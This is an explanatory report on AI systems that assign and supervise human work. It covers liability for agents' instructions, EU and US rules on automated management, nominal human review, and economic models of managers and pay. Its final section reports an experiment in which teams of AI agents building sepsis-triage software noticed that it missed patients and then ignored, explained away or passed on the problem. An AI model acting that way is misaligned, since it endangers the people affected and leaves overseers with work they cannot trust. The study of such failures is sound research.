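Between April and July 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios from work and everyday life. When asked how far the AI should lead if they did the task together, their answers averaged 2.65 on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely". On a similar scale, their trust averaged 3.02 for an AI agent alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 percent of cases overall, but in only 11 percent of work cases.

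The survey also asked people who wanted at least some AI help to describe how it should work. In 48 percent of the answers the researchers could classify, people wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 8.8 percent they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what it did. For example, one person wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The 8.8 percent figure probably understates how many people wanted final authority, because the question didn't mention approval and many may have assumed they would have it.

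These respondents were imagining themselves as users of an AI system, and people seem much more reluctant to work under one. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults whether they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. Fifteen percent were willing, according to ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026). HRD's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* reports that 80 percent were unwilling, as were 82 percent of Gen Z, the youngest adults, and that results were similar across incomes and types of job.

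The poll measures how many people object but not how strongly. Someone who would accept an AI supervisor for an extra 50 cents an hour counts as unwilling, just like someone who would never accept one. Asking respondents how much extra pay they would need could distinguish these people, and would also show how much an employer could save in wages by keeping a human supervisor.

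## Who answers for an assignment, and what the law allows

In law, anyone who takes a job under an AI supervisor still works for a human being or a company. An employer owes its workers wages, notice and a safe place to work, and the law places such duties only on human beings ("natural persons") and organisations such as companies ("legal persons"). An AI system is neither. It also owns nothing, so no one could collect damages from it.

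Someone else therefore has to be responsible for a contract made by an AI agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary on RentAHuman, lists three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The account's owner is usually the obvious choice, because it gave the agent its goal and its money. In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its website chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds, by arguing before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

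However, an AI system could run a company, which is a legal person. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its workers with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owner. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. A worker could sue such a company but collect only what it had. If she had lost €6,000 and the company had €2,000 and no insurance, she would recover a third of her loss.

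### A courier on a rotten staircase

Suppose a property company asks its AI agent to get keys from an empty building. A surveyor has emailed the company that the back stairs are rotten. The agent has access to the email but doesn't connect it with the errand. It books a courier through a delivery platform and tells her to use the back stairs. A step gives way, she breaks her wrist, and she loses €3,000 in earnings while it heals.

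| Whom she could claim against | Why they might have to pay | Their likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The property company | It had the warning, and its agent sent her there | Nobody at the company chose the back stairs |
| The platform | An employer must keep its workers reasonably safe | She is self-employed |
| A subcontractor, if one pays her | It is her employer on paper | It knew nothing about the building |
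| The agent's developer | The agent was defective | The agent worked as advertised |

Her best claim is probably against the property company, because whoever controls a building usually owes visitors reasonable care. JURIST notes that civil liability tends to depend on what a defendant should have foreseen, and that an agent can issue an instruction that nobody wrote, reviewed or could have predicted. Unforeseeability looks like a weak defence here, since anyone can foresee that rotten stairs will hurt a visitor. It would be a stronger defence if the agent had decided by itself to send her onto the roof.

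An injured courier's claim against the platform depends on whether she is an employee. In many countries, an employee hurt at work can claim from an insurance scheme without proving fault. A self-employed courier has to prove that someone else was at fault or bear the loss herself. Courts disagree about the status of platform workers. JURIST notes that the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers the right to a minimum wage in 2021, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

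JURIST argues that exact instructions strengthen the case that someone is an employee, because they leave the worker little room for judgement. But the courier's instructions came from the property company's agent. The platform can reply that it never told her how to do the job, and the property company can reply that it hired her for only twenty minutes. Each did part of what an employer does, so she could end up with no employer.

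Subcontractors make this worse. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports making German food-delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. The EU has chosen a milder remedy in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Workers hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those hired directly, where appropriate through joint and several liability. If such liability covered the courier's loss, she could collect all €3,000 from either the platform or the subcontractor and leave them to divide the cost.

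To claim against the developer, she would have to show that the agent was defective. New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and don't require proof of negligence. It is unclear whether failing to connect an email with an errand counts as a defect.

Criminal liability is harder to assign, since most crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. In a hypothetical example from JURIST, an agent asks one worker to note when someone leaves a building each morning, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. The workers are unknowingly helping a stalker, who is plainly guilty. But if the agent devised an unlawful step that its user never wanted, a prosecutor might find that nobody had the required state of mind.

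### Software may assign the work

Three EU laws and a Californian bill, SB 7, show how lawmakers have approached automated management. The EU laws are the Platform Work Directive, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. None of the four contains a general ban on AI systems assigning tasks.

| Text | Position in December 2026 | May software assign tasks? | What needs a person |
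|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Yes, unless the effect on the worker is significant | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | Due in national law by December 2 | Yes, if the platform explains and supervises it | Suspension, dismissal and anything equally harmful |
| AI Act | Rules on managing workers start in December 2027 | Yes, with extra duties if it judges behaviour or character | Oversight of the system |
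| California's SB 7 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Yes, with notice to workers | Discipline and dismissal |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Giving a driver one trip more or less would rarely be significant, but removing a driver's access to the app is. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

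The fine concerned deactivations over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and did not cover Uber's dispatching. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human had intervened at all. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

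The Platform Work Directive comes closest to regulating assignments themselves, because it covers automated systems that affect "access to and the organisation of work assignments". Platforms must tell workers which main parameters the software uses and how much each one counts. A driver could learn, for example, that the dispatch rule favours people who have had few trips that day. Platforms must explain any automated decision on request. They must also have enough trained staff to supervise the software, and those staff must be able to override it without being dismissed for doing so.

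Only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer within two weeks if she asks for a review. Self-employed workers have these rights too. The duty to assess whether the software endangers people's health, which might have helped the courier, covers only employees. The directive makes it easier for her to be classified as an employee, by presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts that existed before December 2, 2026 and were still running on that day, the presumption applies only from that date.

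A platform could get rid of a courier by sending her less work instead of suspending her. Suppose she normally gets 40 parcels a week and the software cuts this to four. Her account is still open, but she has lost 90 percent of her income. The directive also requires people to make "any other decision of equivalent detriment", which could cover her case, though courts will have to decide how large a cut is equivalent to a suspension. Older law sometimes helps. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully reduced access to shifts for riders who had missed work, even because of illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

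The directive applies only to digital platforms that organise work for customers. It would not cover a European shop run like Andon Market, no matter how the shop's AI manager treated the staff.

Most platform workers can't yet use these rights either. A directive instructs governments to pass their own laws, and Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four EU countries missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have complied in part. Germany had published no draft by the start of December. A German courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, although German courts should interpret existing law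 in line with it where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delaying a law on whistleblowers.

The AI Act instead classifies systems by risk. A system is high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", because, according to the Act's *Recital 57*, such systems can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights. Software that gives the best jobs to people it rates as reliable would be high-risk, but software that sends the nearest driver probably would not. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and tell workers about it before using it. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the National Law Review gives the new date as December 2,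 2027.

In the United States, California's legislature passed SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required employers to notify workers before using software for decisions such as assigning work, and barred them from relying solely on it to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that the notices would cover even harmless tools. He wanted to see first how new rules from the state's privacy agency worked. Those rules, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, also cover software that allocates work with little human involvement, and mainly require businesses to disclose it. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to disclose its use in employment decisions, but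 does not require a person to make any of those decisions.

### When the principal is a machine

These laws set out what companies owe workers but barely cover how an AI system should delegate. Guggenberger and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners to find out how far principal-agent theory can help. Much of it applies, since an AI agent and a courier can also have different goals and information. Under the theory, a principal can deal with hidden information by screening applicants and looking for signals of skill, and with hidden action by monitoring the work and paying for results, all of which software can do cheaply.

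None of the standard remedies would have helped the courier, because they protect a principal from a worker who knows more, and here the principal's side had information that she lacked. Paying her for results could have made things worse, since a bonus for speed would have discouraged her from testing the stairs.

The theory also assumes that both parties look after their own interests. A human principal who loses money when a job goes wrong has a reason to be careful. An AI agent loses nothing itself, and the owner who bears the loss may not know the job exists. Guggenberger and colleagues add that people who hand over control of delegation may no longer know who is accountable, and that workers who can't see an AI's rules may distrust it or work against it. They conclude that AI-to-human delegation creates new tensions and needs mechanisms beyond the classical remedies.

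Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which a delegator explicitly passes on authority and responsibility with each task, and adjusts its supervision to what could go wrong. It might monitor a job continuously, at intervals or only when something unusual happens. For tasks that can't be undone, they call for stricter limits on authority and for "liability firebreaks", which keep responsibility from slipping further down a chain of delegation. Drafting a message to the courier is reversible, but sending her into the building isn't, so an agent that followed this principle would check what the company knew about the address, or ask a person, before confirming the booking.

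Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation, where a junior pilot may see a mistake and be too intimidated to tell the captain. Platform workers have a financial reason to stay quiet. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. If the courier could turn back when the stairs seemed unsafe without losing pay or rating points, she would be a better safeguard than any check the agent could run remotely.

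The framework can't solve the legal problem, because an agent that accepts responsibility still can't pay for a broken wrist. Each chain of delegation has to lead back to a person or company that can pay. But a record of who authorised what would help the courier prove in court that the agent had access to the surveyor's email, which would otherwise be hard. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the cost of close supervision may make AI the more expensive choice for high-stakes work.

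### Paying someone to click "approve"

If a rule requires a person to make a decision, a company can meet it by hiring someone to agree with the software. Suppose the software proposes 240 driver suspensions a day and one reviewer handles them all. In an eight-hour day, she has two minutes for each. If a proper check, including a call to the driver, takes 15 minutes, the company needs 60 hours of reviewing a day, or between seven and eight reviewers. A single reviewer would have only formal authority, and the software would in effect determine who is suspended.

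She may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They had little control over the system but are held responsible when it fails, which protects the company that built or bought it.

European law already partly covers automated systems that heavily influence decisions people formally make. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally makes the final choice. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a system can also be high-risk when a manager remains formally responsible, provided its output heavily influences how workers are evaluated, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Routine tools with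 little impact can be exempt from the high-risk category, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI*.

Such rules work only if regulators can tell real review from nominal review. The time reviewers spend on each case is better evidence than the share of proposals they reject, because a reviewer who rejects nothing may be careless or may be supervising excellent software. Better still, a regulator could require that cases with known errors be mixed in to see whether reviewers catch them.

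A review can also begin when a worker contests a decision. If one in five of the 240 drivers contested a suspension, full checks would take 12 hours a day, and two reviewers could manage that. There is some evidence that such reviews find mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third had lost access to an app at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, so roughly one worker in seven had been wrongly shut out. But a driver who waits two weeks for an answer loses two weeks' income, and some who never complain will also be innocent. Checks on request therefore work better alongside a human decision than in place of one.

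Neither kind of review would have protected the courier. None of these laws requires a person to approve an ordinary assignment like hers, and having someone approve every errand would remove most of the reason to use an agent. Asking the agent to flag dangerous jobs wouldn't have worked either, because it hadn't noticed the danger. If the property company must pay for the injury, it has a reason to correct that failure, whether or not anyone approved the job. A single €3,000 claim may be too small to change a large company's behaviour, but an insurer covering thousands of such agents would see the pattern and could charge more to cover the careless ones.

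## How firms and pay would change if AI allocated the work

A property company that lets an AI agent send out its couriers needs fewer people to arrange errands. If many companies did the same, they would need fewer managers, pay the remaining staff differently and perhaps offer fewer permanent jobs. Economists usually work out such effects starting from how managers spend their time.

### Why firms have managers

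In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) explained hierarchy as a way to make the most of expert knowledge. Workers learn to solve the common problems in their job and pass the hard ones up to a specialist, who handles only those. A bank clerk, for example, opens accounts all day and calls her manager when a customer arrives with a foreign court order. The bank then doesn't have to train every clerk to handle rare cases or use the manager's time on opening accounts.

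A simple version of this model, which Ide and Talamàs (2023) use in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, gives the number of workers one manager can serve. Each worker takes on one problem and has a chance z of solving it alone. Helping with a problem takes a fraction h of the manager's time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she has n workers, n(1 − z) problems reach her and take up h × n(1 − z) of her time. She is fully busy when this equals 1, so:

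n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

If h is 0.2, she has time to help with five problems. She can then serve 10 workers if they solve half of their problems themselves, or 50 if they solve 90 percent.

The arrangement raises output because it spreads the manager's knowledge across the team. Suppose she can solve 90 percent of all problems and each of her 10 workers can solve 50 percent. If the eleven people worked separately on one problem each, they would solve 5.9 on average (ten times 0.5, plus 0.9). As a team they solve 9 on average, although the manager takes on no problem of her own.

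An AI system that summarises each problem before it reaches the manager lowers h, the time she spends on it, and one that answers workers' questions raises z, the share of problems they solve themselves. Both changes widen her span of control. But z can fall if the firm uses AI as a reason to hire less knowledgeable staff. If they solve 80 percent of their problems instead of 90, her span drops from 50 workers to 25. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) predicts that several ways of using AI will narrow managers' spans at first and widen them later, once AI handles more of the hard problems too. A firm that removes managers early could therefore run short of them when more problems need an expert.

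A firm needs far fewer managers when each one directs more people. With 10,000 workers, it needs 1,111 managers in four layers if each manager directs 10 people, but only 101 in two layers if each directs 100.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) adds a limit to this process. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes that AI can take over routine coordination but that a person must still make some important decisions. AI can draft a newsroom's short reports, for instance, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. Suppose each worker takes up 10 percent of a manager's time, including 2 percent for decisions that only she can make. She can direct 10 people today, and could never direct more than 50 however good the AI became. Managers who need less time for such decisions would lead bigger teams and earn more. If AI could make these decisions too, the model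 would put no limit on team size. Farach assumes the size of the limit and doesn't measure it.

### Who gains when an AI system joins the firm

Ide and Talamàs ask what happens when AI can do either the worker's job or the manager's. They measure each person's knowledge from 0 to 1, as the share of problems that person can solve alone. Without AI, people who know less become workers, and people who know more become managers who help them.

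AI adds a large supply of agents that run on rented computing power and all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can take on problems as a worker, help people as a manager, or work alone. AI that only assists can answer a worker's questions but can't take on a problem itself.

There is more computing power than people can use, so some autonomous agents work alone. An agent with knowledge of 0.85 solves 85 percent of its problems alone, and competition sets its rent at 0.85, where a solved problem is worth 1.

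For their charts, Ide and Talamàs assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and set h at 0.5. In the model, everyone with knowledge below about 0.76 is then a worker, and everyone above that level is a manager. AI's effect on these jobs depends on whether its own knowledge is above or below that level.

Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.425, well within the workers' range. Ide and Talamàs call this basic AI. It makes routine work cheap, so firms want more people to help with the problems it can't solve. The knowledge a person needs to become a manager drops to about 0.53, and people between 0.53 and 0.76 move from routine work into problem-solving.

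An AI with knowledge of 0.85 is advanced, and firms can rent it as a cheap manager. Nobody who knows less than the AI can earn a living by helping others, so people with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85 go back to routine work. The same AI could be advanced in a poor country and basic in a rich one, where people need to know more to become managers.

The table gives the resulting pay for the people who know the least and the most.

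| AI in the example | Pay of the person who knows least | Pay of the person who knows most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic and autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced and autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, but only assists | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable person because she can direct a team of agents. Each advanced agent solves 85 percent of its problems, so she has time to help 13.3 agents. With her help, each agent brings in 1 and costs 0.85 to rent. She keeps 0.15 from each, or 2 in total.

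A worker who can't solve any problem alone loses out under basic AI, because the best managers leave to direct AI agents and less knowledgeable managers replace them. Advanced AI can manage her instead. She needs help with every problem, and each request takes half of the agent's time, so one agent can serve two such workers. The two workers together solve 1.7 problems on average and pay 0.85 for the agent, which leaves them about 0.43 each.

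She does best when AI can only assist. Spare agents then have no other use, so their rent falls to zero and she keeps the whole 0.85. The most knowledgeable person earns less than she would without AI, because the AI competes with her as a source of help and can't do routine work for her.

Anyone who knows exactly as much as an autonomous AI earns less once it arrives, because firms can rent the AI as a perfect substitute. In this example, basic AI cuts such a person's pay from 0.58 to 0.43, and advanced AI cuts it from 1.00 to 0.85. Total pay still rises. If it fell, the firms that existed before AI could hire everyone back and make a profit, and competition for workers would push wages up again. Total output is also higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only assists, so banning autonomous AI would make pay more equal but reduce output.

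Evidence from the labour market fits parts of this picture. Ide and Talamàs cite research that found adverts for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT appeared while adverts for executives rose, as we would expect if AI were autonomous but basic. In experiments where AI only gives advice, it has often helped the least skilled workers most. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were below 1 percent. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents are far more capable, so they may already count as advanced for many kinds of office work.

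### What the model takes for granted

The model's mostly positive result for total pay depends on there being enough work for everyone. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time but scarce compared with the problems worth solving. If there are more agents than problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The earlier example of comparative advantage had the same weakness.

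The most knowledgeable workers gain only while they can solve problems that AI can't. Once AI can solve every problem they can, they lose too, because nobody needs their help.

Firms in the model also have no more than two layers, and employers can see exactly how much everyone knows. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, could not learn this from a short phone call.

Shops like Andon Market raise a deeper doubt about putting all knowledge on one scale. In the model, an AI at 0.85 can solve every problem that a person at 0.3 can. Luna, the shop's AI manager, could set up a shop, which few clerks could do, but it couldn't tell an electrical cover from a coaster, and its clerk could. In such a workplace, some problems need to go up to the AI and others down to the clerk, and somebody has to recognise which way to send each one. A clerk who keeps correcting the manager's mistakes is also worth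 more than the model implies, though he may not be paid for it.

In Garicano's model of the firm, managers wait for workers to bring them problems. An AI system that allocates work also decides what workers should do before any problem arises. The model therefore covers what happens to pay when AI gives expert help, but not what happens when AI draws up a bad plan.

### Permanent jobs and single tasks

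The workers discussed so far have all belonged to firms. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work on a market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as those of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. A firm that employs somebody does not have to pay these costs again for each task.

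In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents could do most of these chores very cheaply. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once, compare them, book the best one and follow up on the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change what firms do themselves and what they buy, but don't predict whether firms will shrink or grow.

Suppose a museum employs a translator at £30 an hour but has work for her in only three hours out of four, so each hour of work costs £40. A freelancer also charges £30, but finding, briefing and checking one adds £20 of staff time per hour of work, for a total of £50. Employing a translator is therefore cheaper. If an AI agent cuts that £20 to £4, a freelancer costs £34 an hour, and the museum has a reason to end the job and buy translations one at a time.

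The effect on the translator depends on whether she can fill the fourth hour. If she fills it with work for other customers, which an agent might also find for her, she earns as much as before and nobody pays for idle time. If she can't, her pay for the four hours drops from £120 to £90. She could ask for £40 an hour to make up the difference, but the museum would then pay £44 an hour and do better to go on employing her. The job is likely to break up only if AI finds her more work or she lacks the bargaining power to get the higher rate.

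Easier searching can also make it harder to choose. Shahidi and colleagues note that many firms now receive several times as many job applications as before because AI has made applying easy. A well-written application also reveals less about the applicant once software can write it. The researchers expect online platforms to respond by charging for some actions or checking identities, which would bring back part of the burden that agents had removed.

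AI could equally make firms grow, because it also lowers the cost of coordination inside them. The museum's agent could plan the translator's week so that she always has useful work. Each hour of her work would then cost £30, less than the freelancer's £34, and she would keep her job.

Ide and Talamàs note that cheaper communication also lets the most knowledgeable people lead larger teams. If h falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a manager whose workers solve half of their problems can serve 20 people instead of 10. Patel imagines a company that goes much further, replacing every middle manager with copies of one AI manager. If large firms stop growing mainly because their managers can't keep up, such a company could become far bigger than any today.

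Farach cites research by Bloom and colleagues in which information technology moved decisions down to workers, while communication technology moved them up to headquarters. AI can both supply information and handle communication, so its effect will probably vary with the task. A translation is easy to describe to a stranger and fairly easy to check, so the work can move out of the firm and into a market. Work that depends on knowing a particular workplace, such as why the night shift stopped using the back door, is harder to sell in pieces because somebody would have to explain the workplace to every newcomer.

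### Fewer managers, for several reasons

Companies seem to be cutting management. According to the consultancy Korn Ferry, about 41 percent of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026). *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a new AI engineering division at Meta has 50 employees for each manager.

Harter's *Span of Control* reports from Gallup surveys that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. But the median stayed at five or six. Much of the increase in the average came from a rise of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people. A few very large teams can raise the average by themselves. If nine managers lead 5 people each and a tenth leads 40, the average is 8.5. Giving the tenth manager another 20 people raises it to 10.5, although the other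 nine still lead 5 each.

Lichtenberg writes that average team size has nearly doubled since 2013 and attributes much of the change to AI. Harter puts the increase at nearly 50 percent and says AI's future effect is uncertain. Part of the rise came before companies had chatbots or agents that could assign work. Companies were also cutting costs at the time, and some had other tools. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* sets out why ordinary software for sharing plans and tracking tasks, without AI, should reduce the need for managers.

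*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on layers. It uses online CVs to study more than 3,100 listed US companies from 2016 to 2023. CVs don't show who reports to whom, so Ewens and Giroud worked out the ranks from people's moves between jobs. If many analysts in a company become team leaders and few team leaders become analysts, team leader is the higher rank. Jobs are in the same layer if people mostly move sideways between them.

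By this measure the average company had ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter over the period. Companies also cut layers after adopting AI. Farach cites a separate study by Babina and colleagues, in which firms that invested in AI ended up with a smaller share of middle-level and senior staff.

AI is only one of the influences on hierarchy that Ewens and Giroud describe. Companies facing more threats in their product markets have fewer layers, and companies add layers when they go public. A company under pressure from a rival might buy AI and dismiss managers in the same year, and its employees' CVs would not show whether one caused the other. The data end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about AI agents that assign tasks. At most, they show that firms need fewer managers when information becomes easier to process.

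Some companies may have cut too many layers of management. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with more layers had higher overheads but were more profitable, though they caution that such results don't prove cause. The payroll company Gusto found higher worker productivity in industries with more managers, according to Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025). Junior staff have the most to lose from flattening, since a manager with 12 people has less time to train each of them and there are fewer posts to be promoted into. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) argues that the pressure to replace people with AI can peak in the middle of the hierarchy rather than at the bottom.

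The managers who remain could be paid more or less. Lichtenberg describes research by the MIT economists Neil Thompson and David Autor, who found that wages tend to rise when automation removes the parts of a job that need least expertise. When it removes the expert part, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers, wages fall. An AI system that only fills in timesheets leaves a manager more time for the skilled part of her job. If the system instead decides who should do what, it takes over much of the skilled part, and more people could then do the rest.

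Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often reorganised little, even when individual workers became more productive. In contrast, they found that AI led open-source software developers to spend more time coding and less time managing projects.

### Teams of agents in which nobody is responsible

A company could also replace a whole department, managers included, with AI agents. Patel expects copies of one system to work well together because they have the same aims. Experiments on teams of agents suggest that shared aims aren't enough.

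In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of nine, with one agent as project manager and eight writing code. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. One job was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

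The agents could not meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would cost $1,445 per patient even if the software discharged everyone else. The agents therefore had to trade off saving lives against saving money, and the teams put less weight on lives than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software.

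The project manager had split the job into eight parts, and the coders tended to stay within their own. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. Team agents that did notice were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

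Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team. The table compares some of them with the ordinary team across all five models.

| Arrangement | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 13 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points higher |
| One agent working alone | 24 points higher |
| Team with one agent named as safety lead | 26 points higher |
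| Team with a safety lead and a document | 32 points higher |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and the power to change any file, including those written by other coders. Safety did not reliably improve when agents reviewed each other's work, even if they were told to look for safety problems, or when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for safety. The remedy was to give one agent both the duty and the power to act on it, which is much of what a good human manager has.

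Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis case better than some others. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents on that job. In a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same differences consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest on news, so an employer can't assume that a team that did well on one job will be safe on another. All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may behave differently.

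Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when lives are at stake. But the team that caught fewer cases also spent less, and a hospital's finance director might have preferred that team. An owner who looked only at the costs might not notice that the team had made a choice between catching cases and saving money.

These results suggest that a firm run by agents would still need something like a manager for each project, even if it no longer needed one to schedule work or pass on messages. An agent can be that manager, as in the experiment, but a person or a company would still have to be responsible for what it approved.
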